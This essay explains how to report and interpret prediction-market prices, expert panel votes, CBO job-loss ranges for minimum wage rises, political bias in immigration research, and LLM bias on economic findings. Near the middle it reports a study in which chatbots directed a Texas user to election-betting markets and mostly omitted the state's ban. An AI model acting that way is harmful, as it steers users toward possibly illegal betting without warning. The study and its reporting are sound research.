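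The two studies disagree about whether more money in a market makes its prices more accurate. Crane and Strumpf blame thin trading for the poor House forecasts and the $850 betting limit for PredictIt's weaker presidential score. Clinton and Huang found that PredictIt was the most accurate exchange, and they found no link between trading activity and accuracy among contracts of the same type. So a model shouldn't treat high trading volume as proof that a price is right.

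An AI model should not treat each exchange's price as an independent estimate. In *Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets*, Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied trading on nine platforms in 2024. They estimated that Polymarket and Betfair, a betting exchange, accounted for nearly 85% of the new information reaching prices, and that the other platforms mostly followed.

### The 2026 midterms

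Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Just before the vote, Polymarket gave them a 94.5% chance of winning the House and 76% for the Senate, and Kalshi's prices were within a point of those, according to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026). Morris's own model, FiftyPlusOne, gave 98% and 79%, and Silver Bulletin gave 96% and 82%. The Economist gave a lower probability than the markets for the House and even odds for the Senate.

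The *New York Times* analysed the whole campaign and found that markets did no better than election forecasts for most of it, but did better near Election Day, when polls had become stale (Political Wire, *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?*, 2026). This makes sense, since traders can react to the last week's news, while polling models can't reflect it until new polls come out.

Comparisons of forecasts for individual races have had mixed results. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its own forecasters a better Brier score than Polymarket on sixteen Senate races, 0.086 against 0.101, assuming that the Democrat won in Alaska. If she lost, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. McClure (2026) found Polymarket more accurate than Silver's model on House races in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, but warned against generalising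 from one contest.

The problem of linked races also applies here. The superforecasters gave Democrats higher chances than Polymarket did in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all three. Anyone who had leaned Democratic for no good reason would also have gained in those races. The markets benefited in 2024 from giving Republicans higher chances than the models did, and the most confident models benefited in 2026 from favoring Democrats more than the markets did. The markets may lean slightly Republican, but two elections are too few to establish that. Crane and Strumpf cite a study by the economist Eric Zitzewitz of betting returns from 1880 to 2025, which found that neither left-leaning nor right-leaning candidates were overpriced.

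### Partisans, large traders and manipulation

Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male, and half were under 30. To test whether these traders bet on the candidates they liked, as critics expected, Crane and Strumpf estimated their politics from how their zip codes voted. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. Among people with ten trades or fewer, the share of money bet on Republicans was about 7 percentage points higher for those from Republican areas than for those from Democratic areas. There was no gap among people with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the volume.

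The likely reason is that a Harris supporter who expects Trump to win can make money by buying Trump contracts, and people who trade a lot care about making money. But most of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held both sides of a contract, and their positions may be a poor guide to their opinions. Heavy traders who bet mainly on one side still showed a gap of about 5 points.

Evidence from Kalshi suggests that large trades are not especially well informed. Le found a slope of 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts, compared with 1.19 for single contracts, so the prices of the large trades were further from calibrated. The result didn't hold up reliably on Polymarket.

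The best-known large trader appeared on Polymarket in October 2024 and used several accounts to build a position of more than $30 million on Trump. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested that this was probably manipulation, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) reports that the trader stood to make almost $50 million and treats the episode as a case of a large trader making prices more accurate. That may be right, but one win doesn't show that he knew more than the market. While he was buying, outsiders couldn't tell whether he had information, wanted to influence the campaign or was overconfident.

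Keeping a market price wrong is expensive when many other people are trading. Someone who keeps a contract's price 5 cents above its true value has to buy from everyone who notices, and loses an average of 5 cents on each contract. It can be cheap when there are few other traders. ACDC's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) counted 7,466 markets on that year's congressional races, with $133 million spent by 10 August. That averages less than $18,000 per market, and most probably had far less, because spending is concentrated in the famous races.

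Good Authority quotes a scenario by the political scientist Andy Hall in which JD Vance's prediction-market price jumps for no visible reason in October 2028. CNN, which has a partnership with Kalshi, covers the jump around the clock. Democrats call the market rigged, and nobody can quickly find out whether they are right. Hall notes that manipulation is difficult and may not change any votes. But a chatbot that repeated the latest price to millions of people would give manipulators more reason to try.

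Trading on inside information makes a market's price more accurate at other traders' expense. For example, a speechwriter who knows whether a candidate will say a certain word can profit by betting on it. The speechwriter could also add the word to win the bet. A sudden jump in price might come from inside knowledge, manipulation or a mistake, so an AI model would do better to report the past week's average along with the latest price.

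### What a model should do with a price

The safest way to use a price is to report it as a fact about a market: "Just before the election, Polymarket traders were paying 76 cents for a contract that Democrats would win the Senate." This statement is true even if the traders were wrong. The model should name the platform and the date and say how much money had been traded, or leave the price out if the total was only a few thousand dollars.

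Correcting the price is riskier. In August 2026, Kalshi's traders gave a Wisconsin candidate named Hong a 95% chance, and Hong lost. Fortune (2026) reports that one of Kalshi's founders replied, "5% is not 0%," and she was right that a single miss doesn't discredit a forecast. But a model that had applied a slope of 1.5, about what Le found for the last two days, would have raised the 95% to 98.8%, leaving the other candidates a combined chance of about 1 in 84. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026) also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report of surprises in Brazil and Serbia. Such lists leave out the favourites who won, so they can't settle whether political prices are too close to 50%, but they are a good reason to present the correction as a range. For a 70-cent contract a week before an election, a model could say "70%, or perhaps as high as 83% if past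 patterns hold".

A model can also form its own view, but it may share the market's mistakes. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, studied 65 Polymarket contracts on whether one side in the war in Ukraine would take or hold particular places. On average, prices overstated the chance of Russian captures by 3.5 percentage points. This is weak evidence by itself, since only three of the contracts resolved "yes", and two or three more would have brought the average error close to zero. They then asked three language models to predict where the prices would go. The models' predictions were 2.0 points too high when they had only price data and a description of the market, and 3.4 points too high when they also had English-language news, a war map and traders' comments. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the error.

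So reading more news doesn't necessarily give a model a useful second opinion. A model can also nearly copy the market price, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench. A model that gives its own probability alongside a market price should say whether it had seen the price and explain any difference, for instance by citing a poll released since the price was recorded.

A model can also quote a market's price without linking to the market or sending the user there to bet. In *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) gave five chatbots a prompt from a user who lived in Austin, wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race, and asked for the odds and where to bet. In 48 of 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market. Texas law prohibits betting on elections, although the platforms argue that federal law overrides such bans. Every chatbot mentioned the prohibition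 when asked about it directly, but fewer than half of the answers to the betting question did. The prompt asked for a place to bet, so the test doesn't show what happens when somebody only asks who will win. But Kalshi and Polymarket have announced deals to supply data to Google, Perplexity and Grok, which makes it easy for an answer about an election to become an advertisement for a bet.

### Disputes that no market covers

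According to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026), supporters of prediction markets have argued for decades that more bettors would give society more foresight. Many people now bet on these markets, but two-thirds of the Kalshi trades in Le's data were on sports.

Many political disputes could never have a prediction market, because no source could settle the bets. An election has an official count, and Polymarket settles its contracts on Ukrainian towns using maps from two groups that track the front line. No such source exists for whether a law reduced burglaries.

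An exchange can offer a contract on a substitute question, such as whether next year's official burglary count will be below this year's. But burglaries could fall because the economy improved, so a price of 80 cents doesn't mean there is an 80% chance that the law worked. Similarly, the price of a contract on whether the US government will conclude by 2030 that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory would depend as much on who wins the next presidential election as on what happened in Wuhan. A model can use such prices as evidence about the official count or the government's next report, but it has to judge the disputed claim itself from the research.

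## The minimum wage: an economists' panel and a budget office's ranges

Economists have studied minimum wages for decades and still disagree about how many jobs a large increase would eliminate. This is one of the disputes that no prediction market can settle, so an AI model has to work from the research and experts' assessments of it.

Experts have stated their uncertainty about the US federal minimum wage in two ways. A panel of leading economists voted on it, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, published a central estimate of jobs lost with a range around it. The federal minimum reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and most of the argument since has been about raising it to $15.

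### The panel's votes

The Clark Center at the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business runs the panel, which used to be called the IGM Forum. Econlife (2021) describes the members as varied in age, region, speciality and politics, all with strong academic records. But the 42 members whom the Clark Center lists for a 2015 poll came from just nine universities, including Harvard, MIT and Stanford.

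Members respond to a statement on a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with "uncertain" in the middle, and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The Clark Center publishes the share of members who gave each answer, both unweighted and weighted by confidence. If six economists agree with confidence 5 and four disagree with confidence 9, the unweighted share that agrees is 60%, but the weighted share is (6 × 5) / (6 × 5 + 4 × 9), or 45%.

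The panel has voted on the minimum wage at least three times. The plain vote shares for 2013 and 2021 come from National Review (2021), and those for 2015 come from the Washington Examiner's *Economists split on how $15 minimum wage hits jobs* and Chicago Booth.

| Poll | Statement, shortened | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $9 would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 34% | 24% | 32% |
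| 2015 | $15 by 2020 would make low-wage employment "substantially lower" | 26% | nearly 40% | 24% |
| 2021 | $15 would lower low-wage employment "in many states" | 45% | 33% | 14% |

The rows don't add up to 100% because the plain shares include members who didn't answer. In 2015, five of the 42 members didn't answer, so the 11 who agreed were 26% of the panel but 30% of those who voted. The Cato Institute reports the 2021 result as 50% agreeing, 34% uncertain and 16% disagreeing. Those figures add up to 100% and are probably the weighted ones. Excluding members who didn't answer, the plain shares would be 49%, 36% and 15%, so weighting by confidence seems to have changed little.

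Between 2015 and 2021, the share of economists agreeing that a $15 minimum wage would lower employment rose from 26% to 45%, but the 2015 statement said "substantially" lower and the 2021 statement did not. The rise therefore doesn't show that economists turned against the policy. In 2015 Richard Schmalensee of MIT commented, "Lower, probably; substantially lower, not clear at all." William Nordhaus of Yale thought employment would be lower by perhaps 1–2%. His estimate was the most informative answer in the poll, but he could give it only in the comment box. A reader who sees only his vote can't tell whether he counts 2% as substantial.

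The panel later tried to fix this. Since September 2022, its polls have used only two words for the size of an effect, according to the Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*. An effect is "substantial" if it is large enough to matter for the behaviour involved, and "measurable" if its direction is clear. This is an improvement, but economists can still disagree about how large an effect must be to matter.

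### Why 60% agreement isn't a 60% probability

A share of votes shows how many experts are on one side of a line, but not how far from the line they are. Suppose 60 of 100 economists agree that a rise would cost jobs:

| | Probability given by the 60 who agree | Probability given by the 40 who disagree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious supporters, firm opponents | 55% | 5% | 35% |
| Firm supporters, cautious opponents | 95% | 45% | 75% |

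Both panels would report 60% agreement. If all 100 economists put the probability at 60%, and each agreed with any claim they thought more likely than not, the panel would report 100% agreement. Similarly, market prices may not show how confident traders are in their beliefs.

The confidence rating doesn't solve this, because it isn't a probability. An economist who answers "uncertain" with confidence 9 may mean that she knows the evidence well and it is poor, while one who gives the same answer with confidence 2 may just not have followed the subject. Weighting answers by confidence also gives more influence to people who are confident by temperament. The Good Judgment Project gave extra weight to forecasters with better records, which is a sounder basis for weighting than confidence.

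The economists Roger Gordon and Gordon Dahl analysed the panel's early polls in 2013. They found broad agreement on most questions, especially those with a large research literature, and no sign of separate liberal and conservative camps. The minimum wage fits this pattern poorly, because the panel split despite an enormous literature. Agreement also doesn't show that a panel is accurate. The minimum-wage polls can't be used to test accuracy, because Congress didn't raise the federal minimum to $9 or $15, and the 2015 statement about $15 by 2020 can never be checked.

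A model can still use the polls, but it should report them as votes, as in "In 2021, 45% of the panel agreed that a $15 federal minimum would reduce low-wage employment in many states, and 14% disagreed." It shouldn't treat the 45% as the probability that the claim is true.

### How CBO gets from studies to jobs

CBO starts with an elasticity, which is the percentage change in employment that follows a 1% change in wages. In 2019, it arrived at a median of −0.25 from 11 studies of the workers whom a higher minimum affects directly, plus others in its wider review. At that value, a 10% rise in those workers' wages reduces their employment by about 2.5% in the short run. The few studies that also looked at later years typically found effects about 1.5 times as large. Mainly for that reason, CBO used about −0.38 for a $15 minimum phased in over several years.

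A rough check comes close to the headline number. CBO (2019) calculated that a $15 minimum would require an average raise of 21% for the workers directly affected. Multiplying 21% by 0.38 gives a loss of 8% of their jobs. CBO's full model gave 7%, or 1.3 million jobs.

The studies' elasticities ranged from +0.4, a gain in jobs, to −1.7, from research on Seattle. Future wages were also uncertain, and if pay rises quickly anyway, a $15 minimum affects fewer people. CBO therefore gave a range that it thought had a two-thirds chance of containing the true effect. CBO's *The Effects on Employment and Family Income* reports such a range for each of three possible minimums, all to be reached by 2025. The last column is a new calculation.

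| Federal minimum | Median estimate of jobs lost | Likely range of jobs lost | Chance of any loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 1.3 million | about zero to 3.7 million | 83% |
| $12 | 0.3 million | about zero to 0.8 million | 83% |
| $10 | about zero | about zero to 0.1 million | 83% |

To get the 83%, take the two-thirds chance that the effect is inside the range, where every outcome is a loss or close to zero. A one-third chance remains outside it. If half of that is a gain in jobs and half is a loss above the top of the range, then the chance of a loss is

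2/3 + (1/2 × 1/3) = 5/6, or about 83%.

CBO didn't publish this figure, but it did say that an elasticity above the likely range was roughly as probable as one below it.

The 83% is the same in every row because it depends only on whether the elasticity is negative, and CBO's uncertainty about that applies to any increase. So opponents and supporters of a $10 minimum could both cite CBO correctly, opponents to say that it would probably reduce employment and supporters to say that it would have virtually no effect on employment. "About zero" in the table covers any change of up to 50,000 jobs in either direction, so some of the losses counted in the 83% are too small to notice.

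A yes-or-no claim such as "a higher minimum wage costs jobs" therefore makes a poor subject for a probability. An effect-size distribution, which spreads the probability over how large the effect is, answers the question that people are arguing about. CBO's later reports come close to giving one. CBO (2021) analysed another $15 bill, and CBO (2023) a bill for $17 by 2029:

| Chance | $15 by 2025 | $17 by 2029 |
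|---|---|---|
| About 17% | More jobs | More jobs |
| About 33% | Up to 1.0 million lost | Up to 0.5 million lost |
| About 33% | 1.0–2.7 million lost | 0.5–1.4 million lost |
| About 17% | More than 2.7 million lost | More than 1.4 million lost |

CBO published the two middle rows. The outer rows follow from its medians, which were losses of 1.0 million and 0.5 million. The probability of either a gain or a loss smaller than the median is one half. A loss between zero and the median accounts for one third, which leaves one sixth for a gain.

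The choice of average matters as well. CBO's headline estimate was a median in 2019 and a mean, 1.4 million, in 2021. A few very bad outcomes pull the mean up, and CBO wanted its budget estimates to reflect them. A reader who compared the two headline estimates would think CBO had become slightly more pessimistic about a $15 minimum wage. If CBO had kept using the median, its 2021 estimate would have been 1.1 million, lower than in 2019.

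### Which rise, where, and compared with what

A probability distribution for the effects of a minimum wage increase is useful only if it specifies the increase. Conversable Economist's *Raising the Minimum Wage* (2019) argues that nobody can evaluate an increase without asking "how fast and by how much?" In CBO's online calculator, *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income*, users choose the amount and the year it takes full effect, as well as the separate minimum for tipped workers and whether the minimum keeps rising afterwards with prices or wages.

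The effect of a federal increase varies by state because many states have higher minimums of their own. In 2019 CBO expected about 30% of workers to live in states with a minimum of at least $15 by 2025, where a federal $15 would change little. The effects would be largest in states with no minimum above $7.25. Somebody asking about one state therefore needs a separate estimate rather than the national total.

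The outcome needs defining too. CBO's 1.3 million is the number of extra people without work in an average week. They could be the same people all year, or a much larger group who are each out of work for a short time. Nearly half would be teenagers. The 1.3 million are 0.8% of all workers but 7% of those directly affected, so the choice of denominator can make the same loss look small or large. The estimate also leaves out cuts in hours for people who keep their jobs, because CBO found no consensus on whether average hours would rise or fall.

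It is easy to forget that a job-loss estimate depends on what wages would be without the increase. CBO's mean estimate was a loss of 1.4 million jobs for a $15 minimum by 2025, but only 0.7 million for $17 by 2029. The second estimate was lower mainly because CBO expected wages to be much higher by 2029 even without the bill, so that only 8.9 million workers would earn less than the new minimum, compared with 17 million for the $15 bill. CBO had also lowered its estimate of how strongly employment responds to wage increases. A model that quoted the 1.4 million figure today for a $15 minimum would be relying on an outdated wage baseline.

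Even a complete probability distribution for job losses would cover only part of the dispute. CBO estimated in 2019 that the $15 minimum would raise pay for 17 million people, move 1.3 million out of poverty, and leave 1.3 million jobless. How to weigh the gains against the job losses is a question of values.

### Why the estimates keep moving

CBO's short-run elasticity was −0.16 in 2014, −0.25 in 2019 and −0.2 in 2023. These figures are judgments about a disputed literature, and each change alters CBO's headline estimate of job losses. The Economic Policy Institute, which supports a higher minimum wage, calculated in *Low-wage workers will see huge gains from minimum wage hike, CBO finds* that the 2014 assumptions would have put the loss from a $15 minimum at about 700,000 jobs instead of 1.3 million. A researcher writing in Common Dreams (2021) called CBO's assumptions out of step with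 modern research and cited the economist Alan Manning's survey "The Elusive Employment Effects of Minimum Wages".

The critics had a reasonable case, and CBO later moved part of the way towards them. Their preferred figures were already well inside CBO's range. In 2019 CBO gave a one-third chance to elasticities between about zero and −0.25, which includes −0.16. Someone who had read only "1.3 million" would have seen two contradictory claims, when the disagreement was about which part of the range was most likely.

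Newer research has moved the typical estimate of the minimum wage's effect on employment closer to zero, but economists still disagree. Arindrajit Dube and Ben Zipperer reviewed 72 published studies in 2024 and found a median elasticity of −0.13. In April 2024, California raised the minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains to $20 an hour. Jeffrey Clemens, Olivia Edwards and Jonathan Meer estimated in 2025 that this reduced the state's fast-food employment by about 18,000 jobs, or roughly 3%. Michael Reich and Denis Sosinskiy, at Berkeley, found no job losses. Both teams studied the same law, so much of their disagreement is over how many people the restaurants would have employed without it.

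CBO's central estimate and range are both less reliable because the $15 minimum would have forced larger pay rises than any federal, state or local increase that researchers had studied by 2019. Eric Maskin of Harvard told the panel in 2015 that the increase was so big that he wasn't sure "previous studies tell us very much". To account for the size of the increase, CBO made its elasticities about 20% larger. In 2023 it acknowledged that the evidence for such an adjustment was mixed, since some studies of large rises found bigger effects than it projected and others found no job losses. CBO's range probably allows too little for this kind of model error, which also mattered in the Rootclaim debate. An AI model that uses the range should widen it for a rise much larger than past ones and tell the reader that it has.

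### Incredible certitude, and the case for one number

In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), the economist Charles Manski criticises analysts who make exact predictions from assumptions too weak to support them. One of his main examples is CBO's practice of giving Congress a single figure for a bill's effect on the deficit over ten years. He also describes "duelling certitudes", where two sides publish exact answers that contradict each other. He recommends reporting the range of results that credible assumptions allow.

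CBO's job estimates largely meet this criticism, but its budget estimates still don't. In its 2021 report, CBO gives a distribution of job losses but only a single estimate of the bill's effect on deficits, an increase of $54 billion over ten years. It warns that this estimate is uncertain but gives no range, although the deficit depends partly on how many people lose their jobs.

People usually defend single numbers by saying that people can't use anything else. Manski retells a story that an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range, and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Newspapers have some trouble with ranges too. The Washington Times (2019) told readers that a $15 minimum wage would put "as many as 3.7 million out of work", without mentioning in the same sentence that the loss could be about zero. Wyoming Public Media (2019) gave both ends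 of the range and the median.

The Washington Examiner's *CBO report* made a more serious mistake in 2023. CBO had given a one-third chance of an outcome outside its range, meaning either a gain in jobs or a loss of more than 1.4 million. The article reported a 33% chance of losing more than 1.4 million jobs, which doubles the chance of a very large loss and leaves out the chance of a gain. The Washington Times (2023) got it right, but CBO had made the mistake easy by mentioning the two opposite outcomes together in a footnote.

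The objection is partly right, but it applies mostly to publishing only part of a distribution. Listing four outcomes whose chances add up to 100% leaves much less room for that mistake. If a user asks whether a $17 federal minimum would eliminate jobs, a model could answer, "It would probably eliminate some. CBO's 2023 figures imply about a 1-in-6 chance that employment would rise, a 1-in-3 chance of losing up to 500,000 jobs, a 1-in-3 chance of losing 500,000 to 1.4 million, and a 1-in-6 chance of losing more." The model should add that CBO assumed the increases would begin in July 2024, and that a later start would probably mean smaller losses because wages would have grown in the meantime. If the user wants one number, the median loss of 500,000 jobs is a fair choice, as long as the model calls it a median and also gives the range.

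## Immigration research and the political leanings of experts

Researchers who study disputed policies have their own political views. Immigration is a good subject for asking how much those views matter, because dozens of teams once told a study's organisers what they thought of immigration laws, then analysed the same immigration data to answer the same question.

### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

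For *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and colleagues recruited 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as state pensions and health care. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser had suggested that ethnic diversity from immigration helps explain why North American and European welfare states differ. Every team received survey answers from 31 countries on what governments should provide, and figures for immigrants' share of each country's population (the "stock") and the net change in it (the "flow").

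The organisers tried to remove the usual pressure to find striking results. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, and each team had to submit its analysis plan before running it.

The results still varied enormously. Of the 1,253 estimates, a little more than half were statistically indistinguishable from zero, a quarter were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. Some teams drew separate conclusions for the stock and the flow, which made 89 conclusions in all:

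| Conclusion | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the claim that immigration reduces support | 54 | 61% |
| Support it | 23 | 26% |
| These data can't test it | 12 | 13% |

Someone who read only one team's paper could have come away with any of these answers. The 26% isn't the probability that the claim is true, for the same reason that a vote share on the economists' panel isn't.

Breznau and colleagues then tried to explain why the teams' estimates differed. They catalogued 107 decisions that teams had made, such as which countries to include, and measured the researchers' expertise and beliefs. Together, these factors explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

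In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) thinks this makes social science look worse than it is. The survey asked about six policy areas, including jobs, pensions and housing, so the teams were testing several claims at once. Much of the variation was between estimates by the same team, and most estimates were close to zero, which agrees with the earlier study that every team had begun by reproducing. Breznau and Rinke (2023) answer in *Reply to Engzell* that they wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than to find the best test of the claim.

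Both points are fair, and Engzell's matters more when a model has to state a probability. The claim "Immigration reduces support for social policy" is too vague to be given one. "A higher immigrant share reduces support for state pensions" is more specific, and the teams' results suggest that the effect is probably small, whether positive or negative.

### Did the researchers' politics matter?

The original study found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results. One of its organisers later changed his mind. In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (*Science Advances*, January 2026), Borjas and Breznau sorted 71 teams by whether their members wanted immigration laws relaxed or made tougher. They counted 31 teams as pro-immigration and 9 as anti-immigration, leaving 31 moderate.

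The estimates are on a standardised scale, where 0.1 means that when immigration rises by one standard deviation, support for social policies rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. These differences are small, but the teams differed more in their statistically significant results. Among the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative and 3.7% significantly positive. For pro-immigration teams, 2.8% were significantly negative and 5.9% significantly positive.

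After adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, Borjas and Breznau estimated the gap between the two camps at 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. That is roughly the distance from the 16th to the 63rd percentile of all the adjusted estimates. Five choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap, including whether a team used the stock or the flow of immigrants and which countries it included. Other participants, who graded each team's method without seeing its results, gave the moderate teams the best marks.

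Borjas and Breznau say the original study missed this because its main analysis held the teams' methods constant. If politics influences results by influencing which method a team picks, comparing only teams with the same method will hide the influence. This reasoning is correct, but the original study had also compared attitudes with results directly, without that adjustment, and found no significant correlation either.

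Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduce the numbers but reject the conclusion. According to *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a newsletter post that quotes their comment, the link between politics and results appears only after adjusting for discipline, which means comparing teams with a similar disciplinary mix. Four teams had a mix that no other team shared, so their 80 estimates, which contradicted the hypothesis, had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer significant.

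Borjas and Breznau (2026) reply in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* that the claim of a coding error is "simply false". In another version of the reply, they point out that their critics have rechecked more than ten studies and found every one fragile, and suggest that this record may itself show bias.

Each side also tested many versions of the analysis. Borjas and Breznau ran 883 and found a significant effect of politics in 88% of them, using a lenient threshold (p < 0.10). Their critics ran 84 and found no significant effect in 81. The result therefore depends on how researchers choose to analyze the data, and nine anti-immigration teams are probably too few to settle the dispute. The study is weak evidence that politics affected the estimates, and weaker evidence about how much.

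It is also unclear which result a pro-immigration researcher would hope for. A commenter on the newsletter post notes that some libertarians favour immigration partly because it might reduce support for welfare programmes.

### Skew in other fields

According to a City Journal article about the 2026 analysis, half of the participating researchers wanted immigration laws relaxed and fewer than one in ten wanted stricter ones.

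Social psychology leans further left. In 2015 José Duarte and five co-authors, including Philip Tetlock, argued in *Political Diversity Will Improve Social Psychological Science* that the field had lost nearly all its conservatives and that this harms its research, because liberal assumptions can get into the wording of questionnaires unnoticed and some research questions never get asked. Borjas and Breznau describe two experiments that show how reviewers' politics could affect publication. In one, psychologists reviewed manuscripts that were identical except for the conclusion, and left-leaning reviewers gave better marks to the version in which student activists were the happier group. In the other, Norwegian researchers reviewed a fictitious study on ethnic minorities and rated its design more favourably when the conclusion suited the left.

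Economics is less one-sided, but economists' politics still shows in their work. Zubin Jelveh, Bruce Kogut and Suresh Naidu trained a program to predict economists' party leanings from the phrases in their papers. In *Political Language in Economics*, they report that the predicted leanings correlate with the numbers economists publish. For instance, estimates of how strongly top earners respond to taxes imply an ideal top tax rate of 84% when they come from the most left-wing economists and 58% when they come from the most right-wing. Causation could run in either direction, because an economist who keeps finding that taxes do little harm may move to the left.

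The best evidence on the other side is a 2020 study by Diego Reinero and colleagues, *Is the Political Slant of Psychology Research Related to Scientific Replicability?* They asked people from across the political spectrum to rate the slant of the abstracts of 194 psychology papers that other researchers had tried to replicate. Papers with a liberal slant replicated about as often as papers with a conservative one. They also found modest evidence that strongly slanted papers of either kind replicated less often.

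That should reassure anyone who suspects liberal findings are mostly flukes. But it doesn't address the complaint about questionnaires, since a loaded question will produce the same loaded answer when somebody repeats the study. Replication also can't show which studies nobody ran.

### Estimating what a neutral researcher would find

If results rise and fall with researchers' politics, one could try to work out what a politically neutral researcher would have reported. The calculation is short:

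neutral estimate = average estimate − slope × (average leaning − neutral leaning)

The slope is how much the estimate changes with each step in political leaning. Borjas and Breznau put it at 0.011 per step on a scale from 1 (make immigration laws tougher) to 6 (relax them). If the average team is at 4.5 and its estimate is zero, which is about what the raw averages above imply, we would expect a researcher at the midpoint of the scale, 3.5, to report −0.011.

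To turn this into a credence, we also need to know how uncertain the estimate is. We assume the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. All of these figures are invented except the slope and the average estimate. The last column allows for a 50% chance that the critics are right and the true slope is zero.

| Who counts as neutral | Estimated effect | Chance that immigration lowers support | Same, if the slope may be zero |
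|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Midpoint of the scale (3.5) | −0.011 | 71% | 60% |
| Average citizen, if at 2.5 | −0.022 | 86% | 68% |

The adjustment can raise the probability from 50% to 86%, but even an effect of −0.022 is tiny. It means that a large rise in immigration, one standard deviation, would lower support by about a fiftieth of a standard deviation. As with the minimum wage, a yes-or-no claim makes a small correction look important. A model would do better to say that the effect is probably close to zero.

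The table also shows how much depends on who counts as neutral. The midpoint of a survey scale has no special authority, since whoever wrote the questionnaire chose it. The average citizen isn't neutral either, and would fall at a different point on the scale in Hungary than in Canada.

A more basic objection is that a field may lean politically because of its evidence. If immigration researchers favour looser laws partly because they have read good studies showing that immigrants do little harm, then correcting for their views discards some of what they learned from those studies. The teams in this experiment stated their views before working with the data, but they had already read the literature. It would help to know whether people entering a field lean the same way before they have studied it. If they do, the evidence probably isn't the reason.

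The person making the adjustment has political leanings too. Someone who dislikes a finding can always estimate a steeper slope or place the neutral point further away. If an AI model made such corrections without disclosing them, they would be hard to tell apart from simple disagreement with the experts.

A model should rarely move its central estimate because of researchers' political leanings. It has better reason to widen its range, especially if nearly everyone who studied a question leans the same way. It can also give extra weight to findings that go against the researchers' own politics, which doesn't require knowing how much findings shift with politics or which political position is neutral. If an adjustment changes the central estimate, the model should give the figure before and after.

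### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each side would accept as evidence against its view. Reinero's study of replication used this method. It addresses bias before the results exist, so nobody has to guess afterwards how much to correct for it.

For immigration and welfare, the two camps would have to agree on whether to measure the stock or the flow of immigrants, which countries and survey years to include, and how large an effect would count. People on both sides would need to help write a single plan, because all the teams in the 2022 experiment submitted plans and the plans differed.

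Adversarial collaborations are slow, they need opponents who are willing to work together, and the two sides may still disagree about what the result means. They also won't expose a mistaken assumption that both sides share. But where one exists, a model should generally give it more weight than its own corrected average of one-sided studies.

### Which way models lean on economic evidence

Models learn from the research literature and from what people write about it, so they could pick up the slant of either. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, using findings from leading economics and finance journals. They described the setting of each study to 20 models and asked whether the effect was positive, negative, absent or mixed.

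To find the politically contested cases, the researchers asked four AI models what a supporter of government intervention and a supporter of free markets would each expect. For example, the market supporter expects a minimum wage increase to reduce employment, and the interventionist doesn't. The two expectations differed for 1,056 of the 10,490 findings. Two economics professors checked a sample of 126 classifications, and one accepted 94% of them and the other 98%. In 878 of the contested cases, the published result matched one side's expectation, the interventionist's in 507 and the market supporter's in 371.

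The models were right 70.3% of the time when the published result favoured intervention and 59.8% when it favoured the market, a gap of 10.5 points. To test whether the pro-market findings were just harder to predict, Lee and colleagues had a model rate the difficulty of every item and paired items from the same subfield with the same rating. The gap was still 9.5 points. It was largest in health care (20 points) and almost absent in trade (1 point).

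Three of the 20 models had a small gap in the other direction: Claude Opus 4.6 by 3.3 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.9 and Gemini 3 Flash by 0.4. These were among the newer models in the test, and the older ones mostly had larger gaps in favour of intervention. Newer models have since surpassed all of them, so the gap may be different today.

However, a gap in accuracy doesn't by itself show political bias. Imagine a model with no politics that knows the answer to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest. It has noticed that about 58% of published results in such disputes favour intervention, so it guesses that way 58% of the time. Its accuracy would be

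- 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.577 = 70.4% when the published result favours intervention,
- 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.423 = 59.6% when it favours the market.

These are almost exactly the averages Lee and colleagues found. The sketch is simplified, because real models can also answer "absent" or "mixed", but it shows that a model could produce the whole gap by using a base rate. Matching the items for difficulty wouldn't remove the gap, since the model would still guess in the same proportions.

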